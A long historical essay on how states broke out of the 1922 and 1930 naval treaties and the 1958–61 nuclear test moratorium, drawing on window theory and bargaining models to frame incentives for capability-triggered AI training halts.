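# Breakouts from weapons moratoria and what they predict for AI halts

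## What is a breakout, and what is a strategic window?

In the twentieth century, two great powers left arms limits they had accepted. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, with almost no public warning, after it, the United States and Britain had all paused testing for nearly three years. No treaty required it to continue the pause. Japan had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which capped the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. In 1934 it lawfully gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan was then free to build beyond its limits.

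Did either state leave because it saw a strategic opportunity, and how much did it gain before its rivals responded? The answers matter for capability-triggered halts, which are proposed agreements to stop training more capable AI models once one of them shows a specified dangerous capability. A capability dangerous enough to trigger a halt is probably also valuable to whoever has it, so a party may have the most to gain from leaving the agreement just when the halt begins.

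A *moratorium* is an agreed or declared pause in an activity, and it may or may not be legally binding. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre reviewed the historical record and concluded that legal status has little effect on whether arms control succeeds. They attribute compliance to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They also found that states resist limits on any weapon of high military value, however horrible it is.

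A *breakout* means leaving or breaking an arms limit to build or test what it forbade, whether lawfully with notice or by surprise. A state that leaves in protest and then builds nothing has not broken out, because the purpose is part of the definition. Speed matters as much as the act, because if both sides of an agreement can break out equally fast, neither gains much by going first. In his MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera asks what arrangements would equalise the rate at which the two sides of a disarmament agreement could break out of it.

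A *strategic window* is a period in which a state expects to do better by acting now than by acting later. It can be a *window of opportunity*, in which the state has a temporary advantage it can exploit, or a *window of vulnerability*, in which the state expects a period of weakness and acts to prevent it.

### Window theory

*Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1999) gives the fullest statement of the theory, though it is about war rather than treaties. Van Evera's hypothesis is that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. A declining state would rather fight now than later under worse conditions, while a rising state would rather wait. Power may shift slowly, as when one economy outgrows another, or quickly, as when one army mobilises a month before its enemy's. It may also shift through diplomacy, when a state briefly has more allies than usual.

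The two kinds of window can follow each other closely. In July 1940, with France and the Netherlands beaten and their Asian colonies exposed, the Japanese army's general staff wrote that Japan "should grasp the favorable opportunity that now presents itself". By November 1941 the United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Prime Minister Hideki Tojo was warning that within two years the armed forces would have no petroleum and the ships would stop. The conclusion was to act soon in both cases, but the reasoning had moved from what Japan could take to what it was about to lose. (This was the decision for war with the United States, several years after Japan left the naval treaties.)

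Preventive attack is one of seven effects that Van Evera describes, and some of the others matter more for arms limits. Rising states conceal their grievances and plans until they are strong enough to reveal them. Hitler spoke of securing world peace in May 1933, and Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later boasted that Germany had got through its years of weakness by keeping its opponents guessing. States also hurry or cut short their diplomacy when they think time is against them. States that have risen demand privileges to match their new power, which the older powers are reluctant to give. A naval ratio is an obvious target for such demands because it is a legal limit based on the distribution of power in the year it was agreed.

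Van Evera cautions in his lecture notes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". He judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them. A leader's belief in a window can therefore explain a breakout even if no window existed, and whether the breakout benefited the state is a separate question.

### The commitment problem

Why can't the two sides make a deal? James Fearon studied a version of this question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things the parties could have shared, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. One of his answers was that states cannot always bind themselves to keep the bargain.

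In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a simple model of the mechanism. Two states divide something of value in every period, such as the revenue of a territory. If they fight, one of them wins everything for good, but the war destroys a share *d* of the value. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and from the next period on with probability *p* + Δ.

The declining state can fight now, which yields on average (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) in each period. Or it can wait. The rising state may offer it everything in the first period, but once the balance has shifted the rising state will accept no less than (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), because it could get that much by fighting. If the declining state cares enough about the future, one generous period hardly counts, and it compares the two long-run yields. It fights if

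(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), which simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the declining state attacks only when the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only a twentieth, a jump of just over 5 points is enough. Powell's general condition is similar: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Neither state in the model is mistaken or misinformed. The rising state might sincerely promise to be generous later, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise.

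Leaving an arms limit usually destroys far less than a war does. If the logic of Powell's model also applies to arms limits, breaking a treaty should take a much smaller shift in power than starting a war. This inference goes beyond the model itself.

An arms limit is also one of the few remedies for the problem. Van Evera notes that when windows exist, agreements come easily only if they freeze the two sides' relative power. Chadefaux (2011) makes the point formally in *Bargaining over power*. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war when countries can negotiate over whatever determines their power, for instance by abandoning an armament programme. But a freeze holds only while each side expects to lose by breaking it first, and that expectation can change as laboratories make progress on paper or as shipyards fall idle.

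The theory is less clear about which state should leave. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell predict peace from rising states, which have good reason to wait, yet Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising. Arms limits add a further complication because they hold back whichever side could otherwise build faster. That side may lose by staying in the treaty longer, even if it would gain by postponing a war.

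### Lebow's objection

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states act on such windows in *Windows of opportunity* (1984). He argued that talk of windows assumes that relative military advantage decides whether a state goes to war. He said leaders also consider the absolute losses of life and wealth, which can deter even the side that expects to win, and are reluctant to take personal responsibility for starting a war.

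This has some merit, and part of the evidence is in Van Evera's own book. Between 1950 and 1954 the United States more than tripled its defence spending, from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion a year, and gained a large but temporary superiority over the Soviet Union. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment, but he did not start one. Van Evera concedes that this is a failed prediction, which he explains by the high expected cost of war, the disapproval of allies, and the fact that America's superiority would fade into parity rather than inferiority.

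Van Evera finds windows behind perhaps ten wars, but he starts with wars and looks back for windows. Estimating how often states go to war when a window opens would also require counting the windows in which they did not. He says a full test would take a massive effort to measure windows across history, and he does not attempt one.

Lebow's argument applies only partly to breakouts. It applies more to states that hold a favourable balance than to states that fear losing one, so it does little to refute the idea of windows of vulnerability. The absolute harm is also much lower when the forbidden act is a test explosion or the start of work on a new warship. The point about personal responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a leader who ends a popular moratorium will have to answer for it, perhaps to allies and neutral countries as well as at home.

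### A decision rule, as an illustration

Real governments do not decide by formula, but a simple rule helps to keep the parts of the problem separate:

*A state leaves when the expected value of its lead, minus the costs of leaving, exceeds the value of staying.*

The *lead* is how long the state that breaks out stays ahead. It equals the rival's *response time* minus its *warning time*. Both times start at the first sign of the breakout that the rival recognises. Warning time ends when the breakout produces its first military or technical result, and response time ends when the rival has a comparable result.

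The value of secrecy and speed therefore depends on how quickly the other side notices and responds. Van Evera gives two examples from surprise attack. China took weeks to prepare its 1950 attack on American forces in Korea, but it succeeded because the Americans were even slower to notice. Soviet missiles could have reached American bomber bases in half an hour, but the warning would have come early enough for the bombers to escape.

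In an example with invented numbers, a rival spots a state's preparations four months before the state's first forbidden test. The rival needs ten months from the day it spots them to carry out a comparable test, so the state's lead is six months. Each month of lead is worth 10 points to the state if its programme works. The chance of that is 80 percent, so each month is worth 8 points on average. Leaving the moratorium subtracts 25 points for the money spent, the censure and whatever the rival does once it is no longer bound either.

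| Invented case | Warning (months) | Response (months) | Lead (months) | Expected value of lead | Minus costs of 25 | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is slow to answer | 4 | 10 | 6 | 48 | 23 | 15 | Leaves |
| Rival keeps its laboratories ready | 4 | 7 | 3 | 24 | −1 | 15 | Stays |
| Same, but the state expects to fall behind under the limit | 4 | 7 | 3 | 24 | −1 | −10 | Leaves |

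In the top row, the state has a window of opportunity, which closes if its rival can respond three months sooner. The state in the bottom row has a window of vulnerability. It expects to lose a little by leaving but leaves anyway, because it expects staying to be worse. The rival's readiness does less to keep such a state from leaving, and could even frighten it further.

A treaty's notice period can lengthen the warning time. If a state must announce its exit two years ahead and waits out that period before it starts building, its rival has at least two years of warning. A rival that needs ten months to respond would then be ready first, provided it started at once.

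The value of staying includes the option of leaving later, so if leaving next year would be just as advantageous, the government faces a standing temptation rather than a window. The decision also depends on the gains and losses that leaders expect, which may differ from the real ones. Van Evera concludes from past surprise attacks that political backlash usually cancels the military gain, and a government could easily underestimate that backlash.

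### Three tests for a claim about windows

Almost any year looks favourable or threatening by some measure, so a window is easy to find after the fact. Three tests, adapted from those Van Evera uses for wars, make it harder to claim that one existed.

*Leaders expressed the belief before acting.* Private minutes and memoranda from before the decision are the strongest evidence, because leaders tailor public speeches to an audience and memoirists protect their reputations. Leaders need not have used the theory's terms. In a Cold War article, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* called the whole window thesis exclusively Western and found no Soviet authority to support it, but a Soviet official might well have held the belief and put it differently. Disagreement inside a government is also useful evidence, because Van Evera's theory predicts that the officials who see the largest window will press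 hardest for action.

*The timing followed the window.* The state should move after the advantage appears, or as the weakness comes near, and should have been more patient before then. American policy in the early 1950s passes this test, although it did not lead to war. Officials advised caution in 1950 and 1951, when they thought the country was weak, and took a harder line from Berlin to Indochina once the new forces were arriving. The dates of a state's preparations matter as well as the dates of its announcements. If it began preparing long before the supposed window opened, the window can explain at most why it acted in the month it did.

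*Four rival explanations recur, but they account for the record less well.* A faction or a military service with a budget to defend may have pushed the exit through (domestic politics). The state may have wanted formal equality, regardless of the weapons that came with it (status). It may have left to extract a concession in another dispute (bargaining). Or it may have acted from fear, which is hard to separate from the theory because a state that fears a coming weakness by definition sees a window of vulnerability. Fear is a rival explanation only when it is a general insecurity that would have justified leaving in any year.

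Evidence helps decide among these explanations only where their predictions differ. Van Evera treats Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as weak support for his theory of first-move advantage, because several other motives would have produced the same attack. He also asks whether the other causes would have been enough without the one being tested. Leaders may have believed in a window, said so in private and acted while it was open, but would have left the moratorium even without it.

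## What did the two agreements forbid, and how could a state leave them?

The naval limits came from ratified treaties with a fixed term and a procedure for leaving. The test moratorium consisted of a few government statements, made at different times and on different conditions, and there was no text to sign.

### The Washington treaty of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 (60 percent of the American total), and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage here means the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. The treaty's full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official American series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

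The treaty also stopped the building race. The parties abandoned their programmes and, with a few named exceptions, agreed not to lay down any capital ships for ten years from November 1921. A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate total tonnage limits in the same 5:5:3 proportion. Other warships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build any number of them. So competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

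Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not build new bases or enlarge its repair yards in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and Britain could do neither at Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for its outlying islands, including the Kuriles, the Bonins and Formosa (now Taiwan). The freeze did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's home islands.

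Article XXIII set the rules for leaving. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and a state that wanted to leave on that date had to give written notice two years before. If no state did, the treaty would continue until two years after one gave notice, so a notice sent a month late would have delayed the exit by only a month. The UK Parliament's treaty record dates Japan's notice to 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

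If one party gave notice, the treaty ended for all five when the notice period ran out. Until then, all five had to keep to the limits. They could draw up plans and vote money, but they could not lay down extra ships. Because the limits lapsed for everyone on the same day, the state that gave notice had no legal head start. It could get ahead only by using the notice period better than its rivals or by building faster afterwards.

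The treaty offered two other ways to loosen the limits, neither of which Japan used. A state whose security needs had changed could call a conference to revise the terms, though it could not change them alone. A state at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

Japan's navy wanted a higher figure. The magazine Time reported that Japan's chief delegate, Reijiro Wakatsuki, went to the next successful naval conference, in London in 1930, seeking a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one. At 60 percent the American fleet was two-thirds larger than the Japanese one, and at 70 percent it would have been 43 percent larger.

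The head of the Japanese delegation in 1921, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, nevertheless thought the bargain a good one. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the United States would become less of a threat because it would have to shrink its own fleet in return. Moderate politicians at home accepted the limits because an arms race would badly strain the Japanese economy. But a younger group of officers around Admiral Kato Kanji wanted a better ratio, if not full equality.

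The United States gave up 771,000 tons of existing and planned capital ships, compared with 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, according to figures Krepon takes from a 1968 study by Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi. Without a treaty, the gap between the American and Japanese fleets could easily have widened. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton 2022), a history for the US Navy, notes that President Wilson had proposed in 1919 to add more than 50 first-line ships to the American fleet. The 5:3 ratio therefore limited the United States, which could afford to build far more, as well as Japan.

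Historians disagree about the freeze on Pacific fortifications. Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed both the freeze and the ratio, and accepted them only because it could not persuade the other powers to change them. The museum describes the freeze as something Japan received in exchange for its lower ratio. Krepon quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's stronger judgment that the treaty gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

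The geography supports Tiedemann. An American fleet on its way to fight Japan would have had to cross the Pacific without a new base or an enlarged repair yard west of Hawaii. The Japanese fleet would have fought close to its home dockyards, which the treaty did not restrict. With 60 percent of the American tonnage, Japan's navy could expect to do rather well if it stayed near home, although it could not hope to invade the eastern Pacific. Japan's officers might still have resented the ratio because it denied their navy equal rank.

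### The heavy-cruiser compromise of 1930

A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The London conference succeeded in April 1930, and NavWeaps reproduces the treaty in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

The London treaty extended the pause in laying down capital ships to the end of 1936. It also required the three largest navies to retire nine of the capital ships they had kept, which left fifteen each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan. The same three powers then accepted ceilings, in tons, on their smaller warships:

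| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan got 69.75 percent across these classes, almost exactly the 70 percent it had asked for, and equality in submarines. But the ceilings put it back at 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the most powerful gun-armed ships that any of the three could still build during the pause in capital ships.

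The negotiators softened this with a timetable. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each and Japan could have twelve, but the United States agreed to delay its last three. It would have fifteen by 1935 and could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons would therefore equal 72 percent of the American total in 1935, then 68, 64 and 60 percent as each of the last three ships was completed.

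When the London treaty expired on 31 December 1936, Japan's share of heavy cruisers could have fallen no lower than 68 percent, so Japan never had to accept 60 percent under the treaty. But the United States could lay down its seventeenth heavy cruiser in 1934 and its eighteenth in 1935, so the ships that would lower the share further could be seen under construction before the treaty expired. (The United States could also build light cruisers in place of the last three heavy cruisers, which would have kept Japan's share at 72 percent.) Opponents of the treaties in the Japanese navy, who gained ground after 1930, could point out that if the parties renewed the treaty on the same figures, Japan could expect its share to fall to 60 percent by 1938.

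The London treaty had its own escape clause. If a country outside the three-power limits began building ships that threatened one of the three, that state could exceed its limits after explaining why, and the other two could then make proportionate increases. The treaty expired automatically at the end of 1936, except for its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which had no time limit. The parties had promised only to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. Japan therefore needed to give only one notice, under the Washington treaty in December 1934, to be free of limits on every class of warship at the end of 1936.

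### How the test moratorium came about

The nuclear pause began in a much less orderly way. By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had made a test ban a popular cause. In August 1957 the Western powers proposed a two-year suspension while experts worked out an inspection system, as the Australian prime minister Robert Menzies recalled four years later in his *Statement by the Prime Minister*, but the proposal came to nothing.

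On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its tests. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Eisenhower told the Soviet leader that the halt came just after a Soviet series "of unprecedented intensity" and that Moscow had reserved the right to test again if the United States went ahead with a series it had announced long before. The United States and Britain tested through the summer.

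Meanwhile, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that monitoring a ban was technically possible. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower made the offer on which the moratorium was based. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he proposed talks on a treaty and said the United States would withhold its tests for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the treaty, the suspension would continue year by year if inspectors were in place and the powers were making progress on wider disarmament. Britain made the same one-year offer.

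The Soviet government did not accept these terms. In a reply circulated by the United Nations, it agreed to negotiate in Geneva but suggested limiting the talks to two or three weeks; they lasted more than three years. On 31 October, as the talks opened, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations forwarded a longer statement in Sobolev's *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (1958). The statement called a one-year suspension "utterly unacceptable", arguing that a year was just the time needed to analyse one series of tests and prepare another. It demanded a permanent ban and claimed that, until there was one, the Soviet Union had the right to match every American and British explosion since 31 March. It counted about fifty American explosions in that period.

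The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October without a matching Soviet promise, and the Soviet Union went on testing into November. On 7 November, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer, but that it would not resume testing "for the time being". Britain did the same. The following July, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the Soviet tests had "formally released" both countries from their undertaking (Hansard, *Nuclear Tests*).

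The Soviet Union then stopped testing too. So in practice the moratorium began after its first condition had failed, and for most of a year the only promise in force was the Western one not to test "for the time being".

The three governments finally made parallel declarations in August 1959. The United States extended its suspension by two months, to 31 December, because the Geneva talks had paused ahead of a meeting between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Time reported that Britain followed at once and the Soviet Union responded the next day. In the text printed in the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*, the Soviet Union pledged not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests", so only a Western resumption would free it from the pledge.

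These declarations overlapped for four months. On 29 December 1959, two days before the moratorium was to expire and with no agreement in sight, Eisenhower issued his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce its intention before resuming. In the meantime, it would continue its weapons research, including laboratory experiments. A government draft from the following day, by Bankhardt (1959), stated more bluntly that the president had announced that the United States would not extend the moratorium.

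From January 1960, the two superpowers were under different promises. The Soviet Union had said it would not test first, but had never promised to give warning before testing. The United States no longer promised to refrain from testing, only to give warning beforehand, though it did refrain until September 1961. If the Soviet Union resumed testing first, it would break a public pledge but no promise to give notice, so the resumption could come as a complete surprise.

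France was an ally of the United States and Britain, but it took no part in the Geneva talks or the moratorium. It tested in the Sahara despite a campaign by African opponents, and by 1961 it was the fourth country to have exploded a nuclear weapon. The Soviet pledge depended on what "the Western Powers" did. In the context of Geneva, that could mean just the United States and Britain, the two Western governments at the talks, and the word "resume" hardly fit a country that had never tested before. On a broader reading, a test by any NATO member would release Moscow from its pledge. The moratorium didn't name the parties or provide a meeting where they could argue about the wording, as a treaty might have, so each government could interpret the pledge as it liked.

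### What each side could see

The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspectors, so rivals learned about new ships largely from the governments that built them. The Washington treaty required each party to tell the others when it authorised a replacement capital ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship was, then confirm the dimensions on completion. The London treaty required similar reports on smaller warships within a month, including the calibre of their largest guns.

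Building a capital ship was slow and hard to hide. The Washington rules let a navy lay down a replacement seventeen years after completing the old ship and retire the old ship at twenty years, which suggests that the drafters expected construction to take about three years. An observer near the shipyard could see a large hull being built, but would find it harder to tell whether the finished ship would weigh 35,000 tons or somewhat more. States also did not have to disclose their design work or the capacity of their shipyards. A state could not plausibly build a secret fleet, but it could understate a ship's tonnage or design a ship in advance for when the limits ended.

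Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad. In the autumn of 1958 Western monitors counted four Soviet explosions in the Arctic, and the American Atomic Energy Commission announced them before Moscow admitted that it had resumed testing, according to Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout*. By 1963 the United States had a worldwide network that detected explosions by their sound waves, seismic waves, electromagnetic signals and radioactive debris (National Security Archive, 2013). The Soviet government claimed in October 1958 that no explosion anywhere went undetected, but it had an interest in saying so, because the claim implied that inspectors on Soviet soil were unnecessary.

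Small underground explosions were harder to detect. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. The Geneva experts thought it would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the network was a proposal for a future treaty and was not available during the moratorium. Even with the posts, some underground explosions would have looked like earthquakes, and the Soviet Union wanted what amounted to a veto over sending inspectors to check.

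American confidence in detecting tests fell during the talks. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists a December 1959 telegram in which Harold Brown reported on the latest technical meeting. Its summary reads "foolproof detection impossible, U.S. should resume testing". According to Burr and Montford, new American data suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes, but the data later proved wrong. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that by 1961 President Kennedy's advisers feared the Soviet Union had been secretly testing underground throughout the pause.

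Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the two Western governments would keep to their 1958 offer as long as the Soviet Union set off no explosion that their own monitors could detect. A test too small or too well buried to detect would not have broken this condition in practice, even if it helped the Soviet Union improve its weapons.

The larger gap was that the moratorium banned explosions but not preparations for them. A government could design weapons, dig tunnels and ready its test sites without breaking any promise. Time magazine estimated that preparing a full-scale American test series would take 18 months. Explosion detectors would pick up nothing in that period, and the Soviet Union was a closed society with no inspectors to notice the work. Eisenhower and his officials wanted inspection partly to open that society up. Khrushchev disliked it for a similar reason, and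 wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The longest stage of a nuclear breakout was therefore also the one a rival was least likely to see, and no warning time was left once the first bomb went off.

| | Washington treaty (1922) | London treaty (1930) | Test moratorium (1958–61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Ratified treaty | Ratified treaty | Separate government statements, no agreed text |
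| Duration | To 31 December 1936, then until two years after any notice | To 31 December 1936 | Western suspension to 31 December 1959; Soviet pledge from August 1959, with no end date |
| Monitoring | Exchange of ship data, no inspection | Exchange of ship data, no inspection | Each side's own detectors, no inspection |
| Exit terms | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all | Automatic expiry | United States would announce a resumption first; Soviet Union would not test first, but owed no notice |

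## Why did the Soviet Union resume nuclear testing in 1961?

For two years, the Soviet Union kept its pledge not to be the first to resume nuclear testing. On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he was going to break it, and he announced the decision publicly about seven weeks later. He may have wanted a technical head start or leverage in a crisis over Berlin, feared American superiority in missiles, or given in to his generals and laboratories. These explanations can all be partly true, but some fit the dates better than others. Most likely, the laboratories had weapons waiting to be tested long before July, and Khrushchev's plans for Berlin determined when he let them go ahead.

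### A backlog of untested designs

In September 1958, before the testing pause had properly begun, Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to persuade his government to do without tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reprints the page of his memoirs that lists his proposals. Under these, the Soviet Union would not test for at least a year after Khrushchev announced a halt that March. Designers would rework the devices awaiting a test so that the armed forces could, in principle, deploy them without one. The government would spend heavily on computers and on experiments that simulated parts of an explosion. It would also give up the doctrine that no weapon could enter service untested, which Sakharov thought dogmatic and unsuited to a world without tests.

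Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, broadly agreed and flew to Yalta to put the case to Khrushchev, who rejected it. According to what Sakharov heard, Khrushchev was extremely displeased and never trusted Kurchatov again.

If the doctrine survived, as the refusal suggests, a design that a laboratory finished during the moratorium was of no use to the armed forces until someone tested it. The longer the moratorium lasted, the more of these designs there would be, and the more a government could gain from a single series of tests.

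Soviet laboratories kept working during the testing pause. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) traces the history of the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in October 1961. In later accounts, Russian participants recalled that foreign press reports about gigantic bombs in May 1960 had prompted Sakharov and his colleagues to calculate whether such a bomb was possible, and they arrived at the scheme they later used. They also found the enormous casing of a bomb that the government had cancelled in the 1950s, which apparently encouraged them to build at full size. The National Interest's *Russia's 57-Megaton Tsar Bomb* also describes Soviet scientists developing and refining new weapons throughout the pause.

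### The Geneva talks stall and Berlin returns

Six days after the first test, American intelligence agencies judged in the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that Moscow had visibly lost interest in a test-ban treaty by early spring. Time magazine dated the change slightly earlier, reporting that Khrushchev had decided against a treaty at least six months before he resumed testing.

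The clearest sign came in the spring, when the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his government would accept inspections only under a "troika", a board with one Western, one Communist and one neutral member. Until then, the negotiators had been working towards a single neutral administrator and arguing mainly about the number of inspections. According to Time, the United States had come down from 20 a year to 17 and then 12, while the Soviet Union offered three. Since the Communist member of a troika could veto any inspection, the number hardly mattered any more.

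Khrushchev gave the United Nations operation in the Congo as his reason. He believed it had served Western interests, and he said he could not trust the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, or any other single official with such powers on Soviet soil.

Meanwhile Khrushchev had reopened the dispute over Berlin. West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and American, British and French troops were there under occupation rights dating from the Second World War. He wanted to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end those rights. The Western powers would then have had to ask East Germany, which they did not recognise, for access to the city.

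Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961 and did not settle the matter. They also discussed testing. By Khrushchev's later account, Kennedy mentioned that American scientists wanted to test, and Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would follow if the Americans began. At a Moscow rally on 21 June, according to an Associated Press caption that Wellerstein reproduces, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would test again as soon as the United States did, and he threatened to sign the German treaty before the end of the year.

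Some officials in Washington were considering resuming tests. That month McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, asked the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department for a paper on the subject. ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, collects documents on American nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands. But its notes on the commission's minutes hardly mention resuming tests again until after the Soviet tests.

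### The Kremlin meeting of 10 July

Khrushchev summoned the scientists from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, and told them he planned to resume testing that autumn. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*, the series was already due to start in September, and he wanted a 100-megaton bomb ready by then for its political impact.

Sakharov was the only one who openly objected. He argued that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev was furious. He replied that he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman" of the Soviet government if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*. The quarrel took place on 10 July 1961. In a memoir excerpt in Time's *Sakharov*, he recalled that 10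 July 1968 was exactly seven years later.

Sakharov knew the designs as well as anyone, and he may have been right that the 1961 tests would add little. But he also had moral reasons to want the tests to be unnecessary, which could have biased his judgment. In 1958 he had calculated that every megaton exploded, even in a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years. He had also tried to stop the tests of late 1958, yet he wrote in his memoirs that they turned out to be a great success and technically important.

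Although Sakharov had objected to resuming tests, he obeyed the order and took charge of the largest bomb, hoping that one record-breaking series would be the last in the atmosphere. He later wrote that he had been thinking about such a bomb well before anyone formally asked for it.

It is less clear whether Khrushchev or the scientists pushed harder at the meeting. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, Khrushchev announced his plan, asked for proposals, and seized on the 100-megaton bomb when one of the scientists suggested it. PRoAtom's *Tsar Bomb 50 Years*, an account from the Russian nuclear industry, gives the Arzamas-16 laboratory a larger part, placing the final decision in July, when its scientific leaders reported that they could build a bomb of that size. In neither account did his experts persuade an undecided Khrushchev at the meeting.

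### What Khrushchev told McCloy

Sixteen days later, Khrushchev spent most of a day in the Caucasus with John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds the Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

Khrushchev was surprisingly open about testing. He said his scientists had proposed a 100-megaton bomb and his missile engineers were confident they could lift it. The scientists wanted test explosions, but he had told them that the Americans might test first "and thereby help us". Later that day he said he was under strong pressure because designers wanted to try out the inventions they had accumulated. The dispute over Berlin had increased the pressure, he said, and Western threats of war would help those who wanted his consent. "I have been able to counter this for the time being," he added. He thought public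 opinion might condemn a resumption, but the defence of his country mattered more to him.

This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the scientists on 10 July. It seems more likely that he was hiding a decision he had already made, since several accounts agree that he gave the scientists a plan with a starting date and did not ask whether they should test. But the July meeting may have only set preparations in motion and left the final decision open. That would fit American intelligence's estimate that the decision came in late July, though American intelligence may have known nothing of the meeting. Even if Khrushchev had already decided, he could still have cancelled the series, and he may have wanted to see whether the threat of tests would move Kennedy. He also assured McCloy that his government would do nothing to undermine other countries' trust in it, which was at best misleading.

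McCloy suggested a gentlemen's agreement to stop testing in the atmosphere, which might have saved most of the moratorium. The two countries could already detect each other's atmospheric explosions, so the agreement would need no network of monitoring posts and no full-scale inspection. McCloy was thinking aloud, and said he did not know whether the idea would satisfy the Soviet side. Khrushchev replied that there would be no agreement in Geneva without a troika, that inspectors would be spies, and that a test ban would not solve the problem of war and peace.

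Fear of espionage can explain why Khrushchev disliked the treaty under negotiation in Geneva, but not why he was uninterested in an arrangement that kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union. Five weeks later he began testing in the atmosphere.

### The announcement

In mid-August East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. Historians often tell this and the tests as one story, but the Wall did not prompt the tests, because preparations had begun at least a month earlier. Khrushchev did not call them off after the border closed, either. That month he held another secret meeting with the scientists, who showed him a wooden model of the great bomb. A colonel who was there told Wellerstein's source that Khrushchev stroked its polished surface for a long time.

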